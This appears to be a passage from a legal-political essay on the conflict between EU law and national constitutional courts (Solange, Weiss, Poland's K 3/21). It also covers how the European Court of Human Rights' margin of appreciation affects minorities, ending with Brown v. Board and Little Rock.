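The semolina exporter's case went back to the administrative court in Frankfurt, which still thought the deposit rule unconstitutional and referred it to the German Federal Constitutional Court. That court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974) is known as *Solange I*, after the German for "as long as". The judges held, by five votes to three, that German courts could refer such cases to the Constitutional Court as long as the Community had no catalogue of fundamental rights that a parliament had adopted and that matched the Basic Law's. The referring court had to ask the Court of Justice first. If the Constitutional Court then found a conflict, it would not declare the Community rule invalid, but German authorities could not apply it. The exporter still lost, because the judges found that the deposit violated no right.

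The German Federal Constitutional Court reversed the condition in its *Solange II* decision (1986), a case about importing preserved mushrooms from Taiwan. It held that it would no longer review Community legislation against the Basic Law's fundamental rights as long as the Communities, and especially the Court of Justice, "generally ensure effective protection" of those rights. The protection had to be substantially similar to what the Basic Law requires unconditionally, and it had to safeguard the essential content of the rights.

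The German constitutional court claimed the authority to review Community law in both 1974 and 1986. In 1974 it said it would do so until the Community protected fundamental rights better, whereas in 1986 it said it would no longer do so unless that protection got worse. It also relaxed its standard. The Community still had no catalogue of rights adopted by a parliament, as the 1974 decision had required, but the judges now accepted case law instead.

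The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000* (2000) made the exception harder to use. A complainant must show in detail that European protection of the right has declined generally, so one bad ruling from the EU Court of Justice is not enough. This helps the two courts avoid conflict but does little for the person who lost because of that ruling.

### Powers that Germany never transferred

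The Solange cases concerned rights, but the German constitutional court's 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, added a second ground for refusing EU law. The judges allowed Germany to ratify the treaty but said they would check whether EU institutions stayed within the powers that the German parliament had approved. Lawyers call this ultra vires review, from the Latin for "beyond the powers". The German government called the ruling a "pleasing confirmation" of its policies in a statement reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993).

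The court explained its theory more fully when it approved the Treaty of Lisbon. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the Basic Law forbids Germany to give the Union the power to decide the extent of its own powers (*Kompetenz-Kompetenz*), because voters would then lose control over which powers their parliament had given away. The court also claimed the power to conduct an identity review, which protects principles that the Basic Law doesn't allow even a constitutional amendment to change, such as human dignity and democracy. The judges were unanimous about the result, and seven of the eight agreed on the reasoning.

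A year later the constitutional court made ultra vires challenges much harder to win. A car-parts supplier had hired a previously unemployed worker on a fixed-term contract, under a German law that made such contracts easier to use for people over 52. In *Mangold* (2005), the Court of Justice had found that law incompatible with a general principle against age discrimination. The supplier argued that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by inventing the principle.

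In *The Mangold judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2010), usually called *Honeywell*, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the supplier. The majority held that the German court could disregard an EU act only if the Court of Justice had first had a chance to rule, the breach of competence was manifest, and the breach shifted the balance of powers against the member states in a structurally significant way. Even a legally indefensible Court of Justice ruling would not meet the last condition unless it gave the Union new competence in practice. Justice Herbert Landau dissented, arguing that any exercise of power that parliament never granted lacks democratic legitimacy, however small its effect.

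The first serious test came from the euro crisis. In September 2012 the European Central Bank, which sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, announced that it could buy the bonds of struggling governments. Peter Gauweiler, a Bavarian politician, and others complained that this was economic policy, which the treaties mostly leave to states. They relied on their right to vote, since a vote for the German parliament is worth less if EU institutions take powers that parliament never gave them. In January 2014 the German constitutional court made its first preliminary reference to the EU Court of Justice.

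The Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2015 but set limits on how the bank could use it. In *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016), the German Federal Constitutional Court listed "serious objections" to that ruling, above all that it had accepted the bank's account of its own aims. The German court nevertheless found that the programme did not manifestly exceed the bank's powers. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, could take part if the limits were met, including a cap on total purchases and a ban on announcing them in advance. The German court thus kept its doctrine and helped to obtain binding limits on the bank without disobeying the Court of Justice.

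### Two trillion euros of bonds

In March 2015 the European Central Bank launched a larger programme. The euro countries' central banks began buying government bonds to raise inflation, which was well below the ECB's target of just under 2 per cent. Large purchases raise bond prices and lower interest rates, which encourages people and firms to borrow and spend. But they also let governments borrow more cheaply, reduce savers' income and keep some failing companies in business. The Union is responsible for monetary policy and the member states are mainly responsible for economic policy, but the purchases affect both. By November 2019 the central banks had bought about €2.1 trillion of bonds under the programme.

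Complainants including the businessman Heinrich Weiss challenged the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme before the German constitutional court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2017. On 11 December 2018 the Court of Justice held in *Weiss* that the bank had stayed within its mandate and had not unlawfully financed governments. It asked only whether the bank had made a manifest error or had manifestly gone further than necessary.

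On 5 May 2020 the German judges refused to follow that ruling, by seven votes to one according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020). It was the first time they had held an EU act, or a judgment of the Court of Justice, to be ultra vires. As the German Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) explains, they reasoned in these steps:

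1. Proportionality helps to keep the Union within the powers its members gave it.
2. To judge proportionality, someone must weigh the programme's monetary benefits against its effects on economic policy.
3. The Court of Justice ignored those effects, although it considers actual effects in almost every other area of EU law. Its reasoning on this point was "not comprehensible", so it exceeded its own mandate and did not bind Germany.
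4. The bank's decisions contained no such weighing either, so they exceeded the bank's powers.

The judges said they could not tell whether the programme was proportionate without the bank's reasons. Despite considerable doubts, they accepted the Court of Justice's finding that the programme did not unlawfully finance governments. The German government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had to press the bank for a proportionality assessment. If the bank did not produce one within three months, the Bundesbank had to stop taking part in the programme.

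The German judges wanted a form of proportionality that weighs the harm to national self-government, close to what Davies proposed for subsidiarity. Their demand for documented reasons was fairly ordinary, and the Court of Justice later made a similar demand about the rule on returning lorries. It is harder to see how the breach met the *Honeywell* standard. The excess is difficult to call manifest when the Court of Justice had examined the programme and found it lawful, and a missing explanation seems too minor to count as a structural shift in power.

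### How the quarrel ended

The Court of Justice replied within three days that only it could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records. The European Central Bank also avoided taking orders from a national court. But in early June its governing council discussed the costs and benefits of the purchases and concluded that they had clearly helped growth and inflation.

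The Bundesbank then passed documents from those discussions to the German finance ministry, which forwarded them to the Bundestag. Members could read the classified ones only in a secure records office. On 2 July 2020 the Bundestag resolved by a broad majority that the assessment met the court's requirements, about a month before the deadline.

Some of the complainants disagreed and asked the German Federal Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment. In *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021), the court refused, partly because the government and the Bundestag had "a wide margin of appreciation" in deciding how to comply. The court had criticised the EU Court of Justice for reviewing the European Central Bank too leniently, but it reviewed the Bundestag's approval of the bank's reasons just as leniently, and the complainants never saw the classified documents.

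The European Commission opened an infringement case against Germany on 9 June 2021 and closed it on 2 December, as Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB 'quantitative easing'* reported. Germany had formally affirmed the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice. Its government had also promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding. That promise is odd, because a government that respects judicial independence has few ways to stop its constitutional court from making such a finding.

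Neither court withdrew its claim. The German court has used its power sparingly since then. In April 2021 it refused to block Germany's approval of the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and in December 2022 it rejected the complaints against the fund.

### Poland's version

Poland's prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, welcomed the ruling as one of the most important judgments in the Union's history. His Law and Justice party had taken political control of Poland's highest courts, and the Court of Justice was trying to protect the independence of Polish judges. In 2021 Morawiecki asked the Polish Constitutional Tribunal to rule on the conflict.

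In case K 3/21, decided on 7 October 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, were incompatible with Poland's constitution. Among other things, the ruling denied Polish judges the power to check whether other judges had been lawfully appointed. In July, the tribunal had already rejected a Court of Justice order to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges.

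The German and Polish constitutional courts both put their national constitution above EU law, but they used the claim differently. The German court consulted the Court of Justice first, objected that reasons were missing for one European Central Bank programme, and left the bank an easy way to supply them. The Polish tribunal referred no question to the Court of Justice and objected to treaty articles that Poland had ratified. The EU could have satisfied it only by ceasing to protect judicial independence.

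The Commission sued Poland in 2023, in case C-448/23. Dean Spielmann had defended the margin of appreciation in Strasbourg and later became an Advocate General in Luxembourg. In that role he called the tribunal's position an "unprecedented revolt", according to IEU Monitoring's *EU Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-448/23* (2025).

In December 2025 the judges agreed with the Commission on every point. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), they held that Poland could not use its constitutional identity to escape values such as the rule of law, which it had freely accepted on joining. National courts cannot determine the limits of the Union's powers on their own, and must raise any doubts through a preliminary reference. The judges also found that the tribunal was not an independent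 and impartial court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president. Parliament had elected the three judges in December 2015 to seats that the previous parliament had already filled.

The tribunal answered that the judgment rested on the false premise that European law has primacy over Polish law (Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025)). This was the same disagreement as in 1964, and another judgment from the EU Court of Justice could not resolve it. Polish politics weakened the tribunal more than the judgment did. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, and the new government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings. Polskie Radio reported that the tribunal's judges had gone unpaid for months after budget cuts.

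The EU Court of Justice's reasoning about powers applies to the German constitutional court as much as to the Polish one. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads the judgment as ruling out both identity review and ultra vires review as ways to override the primacy of EU law.

Another challenge came from Slovakia's parliament, which amended the constitution in September 2025 to assert the country's sovereignty in matters of national identity, including family, culture and ethics. The amendment passed with exactly the 90 votes it needed. The Commission opened an infringement case two months later.

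### An aircraft in Dublin

The Strasbourg court faces a similar problem with EU law, because the Union has not signed the Convention that binds all its members. If the court fully reviewed every national measure that EU law requires, it would in effect be reviewing the Union, but if it reviewed none, states could escape the Convention by transferring powers to the Union.

The European Court of Human Rights took a middle course in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005). A Turkish charter company had leased two aircraft from Yugoslavia's national airline. In 1993 Ireland impounded one of them in Dublin because an EU regulation implementing United Nations sanctions required it to. The company had done nothing wrong, and complained that Ireland had violated its right to property.

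The Grand Chamber held that a state is presumed to comply with the Convention when it does no more than EU law strictly requires, because the Union's protection of rights is at least equivalent to the Convention's, meaning comparable, not identical. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient". The company could not show this, and the Court ruled against it unanimously.

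This is close to *Solange II*, but the German court requires applicants to prove that protection of fundamental rights has declined generally, while the Strasbourg court will consider a serious failure in a single case.

*Avotiņš v. Latvia* (2016) clarified the limits of the presumption. A Cypriot court had ordered Pēteris Avotiņš, a Latvian consultant, to repay a debt after a hearing he did not attend, and EU law required Latvian judges to enforce the order. The presumption applies only if the national authorities had no discretion and the EU's own system of judicial supervision had the chance to work, which often means a preliminary reference. The Grand Chamber did not insist on a reference because Avotiņš had not asked for one. He lost by sixteen votes to one, mainly because he could have appealed in Cyprus. But the judges warned that national courts may not enforce each other's decisions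 mechanically when someone makes a serious and well-supported complaint that their rights were given manifestly deficient protection.

The warning took effect in 2021, when an applicant rebutted the presumption for the first time. France had surrendered a man to Romania under a European arrest warrant despite solid evidence that he would be held in a badly overcrowded prison. The Strasbourg court held that France had violated the ban on inhuman treatment.

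The Strasbourg court would have become a more complete outside check if the Union had joined the Convention, as the Treaty of Lisbon requires. In 2014 the Court of Justice rejected the draft accession agreement, partly because it might have let Strasbourg judges influence how powers are divided between the Union and its member states.

### Does an open question keep both sides honest?

Some scholars think it is better to leave the question of final authority open. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued in the 1990s that the EU and its member states have distinct but overlapping legal systems, and that neither derives from the other. On this view, known as constitutional pluralism, a lawyer can say what EU law requires and what German law requires, but no third body of law ranks the two.

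MacCormick mainly described the situation, but two later writers proposed rules for handling it. Mattias Kumm argued that national judges should presume that EU law prevails and depart from it only when it seriously fails to respect principles such as democracy, fundamental rights or limited powers. Miguel Poiares Maduro, the Advocate General in the roaming case, proposed that a national court should justify any refusal to apply EU law with reasons that every other national court could also adopt.

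Pluralists expect both courts to behave better when neither is sure of winning. The Court of Justice has a reason to take national concerns seriously, because a constitutional court might refuse to follow its rulings. Refusing can also damage the common legal order and lead to an infringement case against the constitutional court's own state, which gives that court a reason to hold back.

The best evidence for this is a dispute about tax fraud. In 2015 the Court of Justice told Italian judges to disregard time limits that were preventing the punishment of serious VAT fraud. Italy's Constitutional Court feared that defendants would face harsher rules than those in force when they acted. In 2017 it asked the Court of Justice to reconsider, hinting that it might otherwise refuse to comply. That December the Court of Justice accepted that Italian judges could apply the time limits where disregarding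 them would breach the principle that criminal punishment needs a clear basis in existing law.

Pluralists also credit *Solange I* with pushing the Court of Justice to protect fundamental rights. Pressure from the German court probably sped up a change that had already begun. The Court of Justice's case law on rights grew a good deal between 1974 and 1986, but it had recognised such rights before the German order and had decided *Nold*, an important judgment on the subject, two weeks earlier.

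R. Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech argued in a 2019 article that pluralism gives an excuse to governments that are dismantling their own courts. Their main examples are Poland and Hungary. In November 2016, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary failed to win enough votes for a constitutional amendment against the EU's relocation of asylum seekers. Weeks later the Constitutional Court, which Orbán's party had filled with judges of its choice, announced that it could review EU acts for their effect on Hungary's constitutional identity, and cited German case law in support. Kelemen and Pech want national courts to accept the primacy of EU law without exceptions. They argue that a state that cannot accept an EU rule can seek to change the treaties, amend its own constitution or leave the Union.

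Events after 2019 mostly strengthened their case. In K 3/21, the Polish constitutional tribunal used the language of constitutional supremacy to shield irregular appointments, as they would have predicted. But pluralism may not have caused the harm. Law and Justice had taken over the tribunal years before *Weiss*, and the tribunal had already put the national constitution above EU law in 2005, when it was still independent. The German doctrine gave the Polish government a respectable argument for something it wanted to do anyway.

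K 3/21 would fail Maduro's test, because no legal order could survive if every state could exempt its judges from scrutiny. But pluralism leaves each court to apply the test to itself. Taking objections seriously only from independent courts would partly solve this, but then someone has to judge independence, and the Court of Justice is a party to the dispute. In this case, it helped that an outside court had already ruled. In May 2021, in *Xero Flor v. Poland*, the Strasbourg court had found that a tribunal panel containing an unlawfully elected judge was not a lawful court. The tribunal responded by declaring this interpretation of the Convention's right to a fair trial unconstitutional.

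*Weiss* is a harder case for Maduro's test. Nineteen states used the euro in 2020. If each state's highest court could demand a particular balance between inflation and savings, a German court might require fewer bond purchases and an Italian court more, and the bank could not obey both. The courts could all demand reasons without this conflict, because one published assessment could answer them all. The German court formally asked only for reasons, but the bank's answer included secret papers that other countries' judges could not read.

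## Does deference sacrifice minorities to national majorities?

Germany's constitutional court could resist a European ruling it disliked, but a Roma child in Ostrava or a veiled woman in Paris has no such power and may need an international court to overrule the national majority. Yet the Strasbourg court often defers to states because their decisions are democratic. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti thought democratic decisions deserved less deference when they affected minorities, who can be outvoted.

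### Benvenisti's argument

Benvenisti (1999), in *Margin of appreciation, consensus, and universal standards*, argued in roughly these steps:

1. The margin of appreciation rests largely on trust in national democracy.
2. National democracy works by majority vote, so an unpopular minority can lose every vote that matters to it.
3. When a majority restricts a minority's rights, the reason for that trust is therefore missing.
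4. Those are the cases in which people most need outside protection, so the court should not defer in them.

He accepted a margin for policies that affect a country's whole population. Legislators who pass a general rule may one day have to live under it, which gives them some reason to be careful.

The second premise has wide support. For example, O'Connell (2021) warns in *Law, Democracy and the European Court of Human Rights* that ethnic, linguistic and religious minorities may be unable to influence a system that favours majority rule.

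Benvenisti objected to European consensus for a similar reason. Vogiatzis (2019), in *The relationship between European consensus, the margin of appreciation and the legitimacy*, calls the court's count of national laws "supermajoritarian". But a national majority made each law in the count, so a group that is unpopular across Europe loses at home and then again in the count.

*Judicial Deference Allows European Consensus to Emerge* defends the method by arguing that if the court leaves states alone at first, they reach their own conclusions, which makes agreement among them better evidence. This works only if each state is more likely than not to be right. Suppose 45 states decide independently how to treat a group. If each has a 60 per cent chance of treating it fairly, most of them will do so about 91 per cent of the time. If prejudice lowers each state's chance to 40 per cent, the figure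 falls to about 9 per cent, and adding more states lowers it further.

American lawyers had reached a similar view in a different way. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk mixed with other fats. Justice Harlan Stone presumed that ordinary economic laws are valid. In his fourth footnote, however, he suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may stop the political process from protecting them, and that judges may then need to examine the law more closely.

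John Hart Ely built a theory of judicial review on that footnote in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should leave most choices of value to elected bodies and step in when those in power block political change or refuse, out of prejudice, to represent a group. Scholars call this representation reinforcement, and *Representation Reinforcement in the European Court of Human Rights* applies the idea to Strasbourg.

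Ely's version is more careful than Benvenisti's because it gives an outvoted group a claim only if prejudice explains why it lost. Losing a vote is not an injustice in itself. Burglars, for example, are a minority, but that is no reason to give burglary laws special scrutiny. But the footnote's description, "discrete and insular", picks out the wrong groups in some cases. Bruce Ackerman pointed out in 1985 that a discrete and insular group can organise and bargain fairly easily, while people who are scattered and can hide, as many gay people then did, find it much harder.

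A government might also reply that every national majority is a minority in Europe. Malta's Catholics are outnumbered in Strasbourg, and a court that never deferred could impose other countries' values on them. This is a fair argument for letting Malta run its own affairs, but a weaker one for letting it restrict people who are outnumbered both in Malta and in Strasbourg.

### Crucifixes and veils

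In *Lautsi*, a secular family challenged a tradition of mostly Catholic Italy, the display of crucifixes in state school classrooms. In 2009 the chamber gave special protection to the freedom not to believe when the state expresses a belief and dissenters cannot easily avoid it. In 2011 the Grand Chamber accepted that the rule requiring crucifixes gave the majority religion "preponderant visibility" in schools, but it called a crucifix on a wall an essentially passive symbol. It also found no European consensus on the issue, and noted that Italian schools allowed headscarves and often celebrated the beginning and end of Ramadan.

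Yildiz and Yüksel (2025), in *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash*, note that no state intervened before the chamber, but ten states and thirty-three members of the European Parliament supported Italy before the Grand Chamber. Some judges later mentioned pressure from member states as one factor in the change between the two rulings. This suggests that majorities can organise in Strasbourg as well as at home, though it does not prove that the pressure decided the case, since the Grand Chamber had its own legal reasons.

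The French ban on face veils fits Benvenisti's argument even better. In 2010 the National Assembly voted 335 to one to ban people from concealing their faces in public places. Officials had estimated that about 1,900 women wore full-face veils, in a population of some 65 million. A French Muslim woman who sometimes wore one, and said she did so freely, challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights.

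In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the Grand Chamber rejected most of the government's arguments for banning face coverings in public. Public safety did not justify a blanket ban, because the police could ask a woman to show her face when there was a specific risk. Equality between the sexes did not justify banning a practice that some women defended, and neither did human dignity. The remaining argument was "living together", the idea that people in public should be open to contact with one another, which a hidden face prevents. The Convention does not list this aim, but the judges brought it under "the rights and freedoms of others". They called the ban a "choice of society", allowed France a wide margin, and found no violation by fifteen votes to two.

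Only Belgium had a comparable ban. The two dissenters, Angelika Nussberger and Helena Jäderblom, thought there was a strong consensus, since 45 of the 47 states had no such ban. The majority replied that some states were still debating the question and that in others the veil was too rare for the question to arise. As in *A, B and C*, a count that favoured the applicant did not narrow the margin. Austria, Bulgaria, Denmark and Switzerland have since adopted national bans, so the count is now less favourable to the women.

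### The same ban before the United Nations

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects religious freedom in much the same words as the Convention. In 2018 the Committee found that France had violated the religious freedom of Sonia Yaker and Miriana Hebbadj, and discriminated against them, when its courts convicted them for wearing the niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible. The Committee considered "living together" too vague, since France had not identified any specific right of another person that the veil infringed. It also noted that the law exempted face coverings worn for sport, festivals and other purposes.

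The Committee does not use the margin as Strasbourg does. In 2011 it wrote that it would not use a "margin of appreciation" to assess the scope of free expression. It was more deferential in 1982, when it gave Finland "a certain margin of discretion" on public morals and let the state broadcaster censor programmes about homosexuality. McGoldrick, in *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation*, thinks the Committee should adopt the doctrine because each of its main justifications applies equally to the Covenant, but the Finnish case is a reason to hesitate.

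The veil cases are about as close to a controlled comparison as international law offers, and the two bodies also disagreed about Sikh students. In 2009 the Strasbourg court rejected complaints from Sikh boys whom French schools had expelled for wearing an under-turban. In 2012 the UN Committee ruled for Bikramjit Singh, a Sikh student expelled under the same law.

Still, deference was not the only difference between the bodies. The Covenant allows limits to protect the "fundamental" rights of others, a word missing from the Convention's clause. Yaker and Hebbadj had been convicted, whereas the Strasbourg applicant was challenging the law in general. The Committee's findings, unlike Strasbourg judgments, are not binding, which makes a bold ruling easier to make, and France kept its ban. But the reasoning in *S.A.S.* suggests that deference mattered greatly. After the judges had dismissed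 safety, equality and dignity, they relied on a vague aim and a wide margin, and it is hard to see how France could have won without that margin.

### When majority disapproval was not enough

Other minorities have done much better in Strasbourg. In the 1970s sex between men was still a crime in Northern Ireland. Jeffrey Dudgeon, a shipping clerk in Belfast, complained after police questioned him about his sex life. The British government argued that many people in Northern Ireland strongly opposed reform, and the court accepted that they did. It nevertheless held in *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), by fifteen votes to four, that shocking or offending the public could not alone justify punishing consenting adults for what they did in private. The ruling limited *Handyside*, which the court had decided only five years earlier.

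*D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) concerned eighteen Roma children. According to figures they submitted, a Roma child in Ostrava was 27 times as likely as a non-Roma child to attend a "special school" for pupils with learning difficulties. A chamber found no violation, but the Grand Chamber reversed that judgment by thirteen votes to four, holding that statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the state must rebut. The government pointed out that the parents had consented. The judges doubted that the parents had understood the consequences, and held that nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination.

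*Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017) concerned three activists whom Russian courts had fined for promoting homosexuality to children. They had held up banners saying, for example, that homosexuality is normal. Russia defended the fines by citing the views of the majority of the public. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against it by six votes to one, reasoning that a minority's rights would mean little if they depended on the majority's acceptance. It added that judges may rely on popular support to extend a right, but not to deny one to part of the population. This reasoning is almost the same as Benvenisti's.

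In *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), which concerned three same-sex couples, the court also rejected Russia's appeal to public disapproval. The Grand Chamber held by fourteen votes to three that states must offer same-sex couples legal recognition but may choose its form. Thirty of the 46 member states already did so, and the judges treated this as a reason to narrow the margin.

That last step supports Benvenisti's complaint about consensus. In *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010), a similar claim had failed, partly because only 19 of 47 states then recognised same-sex couples. The comparison is imperfect because Austria had introduced registered partnerships shortly before the judgment. But couples needed recognition at least as much in 2010 as in 2023, and the main change was that majorities in more countries had come to accept it.

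### What the studies measure

Individual cases can illustrate either view, so political scientists have looked for patterns across cases. Their results suggest that the court can help an unpopular group and that governments can make the court more cautious.

Helfer and Voeten (2014), in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, matched Strasbourg rulings on lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people with the laws of every Council of Europe state. They also tracked policies on which the court had not ruled, to separate its influence from a general liberal trend. A judgment against one country made reform in others substantially more likely. In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe*, Helfer and Voeten (2022) estimated that this effect led, on average, to reform in five additional countries within five years and eight within ten.

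The effect varied by country. According to The Monkey Cage's *The imperfect but real effects of international institutions on LGBT rights* (2013), countries with a tolerant public and an urban, secular government reformed without the court's help, while governments that depended on rural, religious or nationalist voters tended to resist anyway. The rulings mattered where the public was hostile but the government was not. There, an outside judgment could give ministers or national judges a reason to make reforms that voters had not asked for.

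Governments can also influence the court. Stiansen and Voeten (2020), in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, found that the court became less likely to rule against established democracies that had criticised it. They compared otherwise similar cases (matching) and compared how two groups changed over time (difference-in-differences).

Yildiz and Yüksel looked for judicial restraint on particular issues. Their data cover 6,430 claims under Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment, in cases decided between 1967 and June 2023. Of these, 325 concerned non-refoulement, the rule against sending people to a country where they risk such treatment. At a conference in Izmir in 2011, Sweden, Slovakia, Turkey and Russia complained that the court was behaving like an immigration appeals tribunal. Afterwards, the rate at which the court found violations in non-refoulement claims fell by about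 27 percentage points relative to other Article 3 claims. This relative fall was clearest for the first six or seven years.

This is the most worrying finding for defenders of the court. Asylum seekers generally cannot vote in the state that wants to remove them, so step 2 of Benvenisti's argument fully applies to them. Article 3 also protects an absolute right, which makes deference especially hard to justify. The drop appeared in less established democracies too, so the court's trust in a few well-run states cannot fully explain it.

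The study does not show that the court decided any of these cases wrongly. It counts every finding of no violation as restraint, although some complaints should fail. Governments may also have settled the claims they were most likely to lose, leaving the court to decide weaker ones. Yildiz and Yüksel doubt that states simply began to behave better, because European asylum policies had generally become harsher.

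For the 2022 article, Helfer and Voeten coded the judges' separate opinions in nearly 400 Grand Chamber judgments from 1999 to 2018, looking for claims that the majority had quietly overturned earlier case law in a government's favour. Such "walking back dissents" accompanied 24 per cent of judgments in 1999–2005 and 40 per cent in 2012–2018. The increase remained after they controlled for the difficulty of the cases.

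Stone Sweet, Sandholtz and Andenas, in *The Failure to Destroy the Authority of the European Court*, reject the conclusion that the court retreated. In their account, most member states refused to curb its powers at the conferences of 2010–2018, and the court kept its basic approach while relying more on procedure and on dialogue with national judges. Helfer and Voeten concede that a dissenter may exaggerate for effect, and that judges may disagree about whether a ruling is a reversal or a clarification. Complaints did rise, but that is indirect evidence about the rights people lost. The complaints also came from every kind of applicant, so the rise cannot show that minorities lost more than others.

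### Would a bolder court protect anyone?

The court's defenders argue that a ruling protects nobody if the state ignores it. Stiansen (2019), in *The Politics of Compliance with International Human Rights Court Judgments*, describes how the United Kingdom refused for more than a decade to carry out *Hirst*, the judgment on prisoners' votes. The United Kingdom completed administrative measures in 2018 but never amended the statute. Russia had already left the Council of Europe when the court decided *Fedotova*, so the couples who won could not expect their government to comply.

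But states do not usually defy even unwelcome judgments. In 2008 the court held that Britain could not keep the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. Although the government had argued that the records were vital for solving serious crimes, it destroyed many of them and changed the law, with delays in Northern Ireland. *Fedotova* also had consequences outside Russia, because the court applied it against Poland eleven months later.

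It is also unclear how much goodwill deference earns. Verfassungsblog's *The ECtHR's Coping Strategy* (2022) describes survey experiments in Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. The researchers told respondents about disputes, such as a foreign criminal's fight against expulsion, and varied who won and whether the European court disagreed with a national one. Respondents cared about who won and hardly at all about deference. If these respondents are typical, a court that wants to please a hostile public has to rule against unpopular applicants. Deference may still placate governments, which fund the court and carry out its judgments.

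The other defence is that judges can keep the doctrine but narrow the margin for groups that need protection. *Affording States a Margin of Appreciation* explains that a state needs "very weighty reasons" to restrict the rights of a vulnerable group that has historically faced discrimination, for example on the basis of sex, race, sexual orientation or mental disability. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the court applied this approach to a man with a psychiatric condition who had lost his vote because he was under guardianship. The case fits Ely's argument because the law had removed the man from the electorate that could have changed it.

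This would answer Benvenisti if the court applied it to every group that fits the description. In *S.A.S.* the judges said they were very concerned by reports of Islamophobic remarks during the debate on the ban, but they still allowed a wide margin. Such remarks are the kind of evidence Ely would have looked for. Follesdal defends deference towards "fairly well-functioning democracies", and France is one. But a democracy can function well for most of its citizens and badly for 1,900 of them, so a court cannot decide how far to trust a particular law from the general quality of the country's institutions alone.

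### Evidence that would decide between them

Lawyers could assess the strength of a sample of expulsion claims from before and after 2011 without knowing their dates or outcomes. The fall in violations would look like a retreat by the court if they judged the later claims just as strong, but not if they judged them weaker.

Testing the argument about compliance means comparing, within each country, how the government responds to rulings that protect unpopular groups and to rulings that protect everybody else. Slower compliance with the first kind would be unsurprising. The court's caution would be easier to justify if a government that ignored a judgment about prisoners or migrants then began to ignore judgments about fair trials as well.

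Researchers can test Benvenisti's premise by tracking laws that the court has left in place. If parliaments often relax them, national democracy deserves more trust than he gave it. If the restrictions stay in place or spread to other countries, as the veil bans have so far, it is a lot to expect minorities to wait for the majority to change its mind.

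## Do local majorities correct themselves? Southern schools and Appenzell

How long a minority has to wait depends on whether local majorities change their minds without outside pressure. Defenders of local autonomy expect them to, as people see how their neighbours live and younger voters replace older ones. They also expect a reform that a community chooses to meet less resistance than one outsiders impose. Advocates of central power reply that a majority that gains from excluding people often controls the vote that could end the exclusion, so it can hold out for generations.

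White majorities in the American South kept Black children in separate schools, and men in the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of cantonal politics. In each case, a national court overruled them. Women joined the Appenzell assembly five months after the ruling there, but most Black pupils in the South were still in all-Black schools fourteen years after the ruling against school segregation.

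### "All deliberate speed"

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court unanimously held that racial segregation in public schools violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Seventeen states required segregation at the time, the eleven Southern states of the former Confederacy and six border states. A few others allowed it, including Kansas, where the Topeka case that gave the ruling its name began.

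The justices took another year to decide on a remedy. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation behind the lawsuits, was willing to accept a deadline of September 1956, but the Southern states wanted no deadline. *Tilting at Windmills* (Rosenberg, 2006) recounts that a lawyer for South Carolina refused to promise Chief Justice Earl Warren an honest attempt to comply, and thought desegregation might not come until 2015 or 2045. In *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court gave school authorities the main responsibility for carrying out the ruling, under the supervision of federal district judges, and told them to act "with all deliberate speed".

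Southern politicians used the time to resist. In Congress, 101 members signed a manifesto against *Brown* in 1956. Southern School News (1964) counted almost 450 laws and resolutions on desegregation that Southern legislators adopted over ten years, most of them meant to delay or limit it. Prince Edward County in Virginia, a defendant in the original litigation, closed its public schools in 1959 and kept them closed for five years.

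In Little Rock in 1957, Arkansas Governor Orval Faubus used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School. After a mob drove the students off, President Eisenhower sent a thousand paratroopers and put ten thousand Arkansas guardsmen under federal control, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Cooper v. Aaron Case*. The school board then asked to postpone desegregation because of the disorder. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court refused and held that its reading of the Constitution binds state officials. Faubus responded by closing the city's high schools for a year. In May 1959 Little Rock's voters removed three segregationists from the school board, and the schools reopened that August with a few Black students. Local opinion had shifted, but only after federal troops had intervened and white families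 had also gone without schools.

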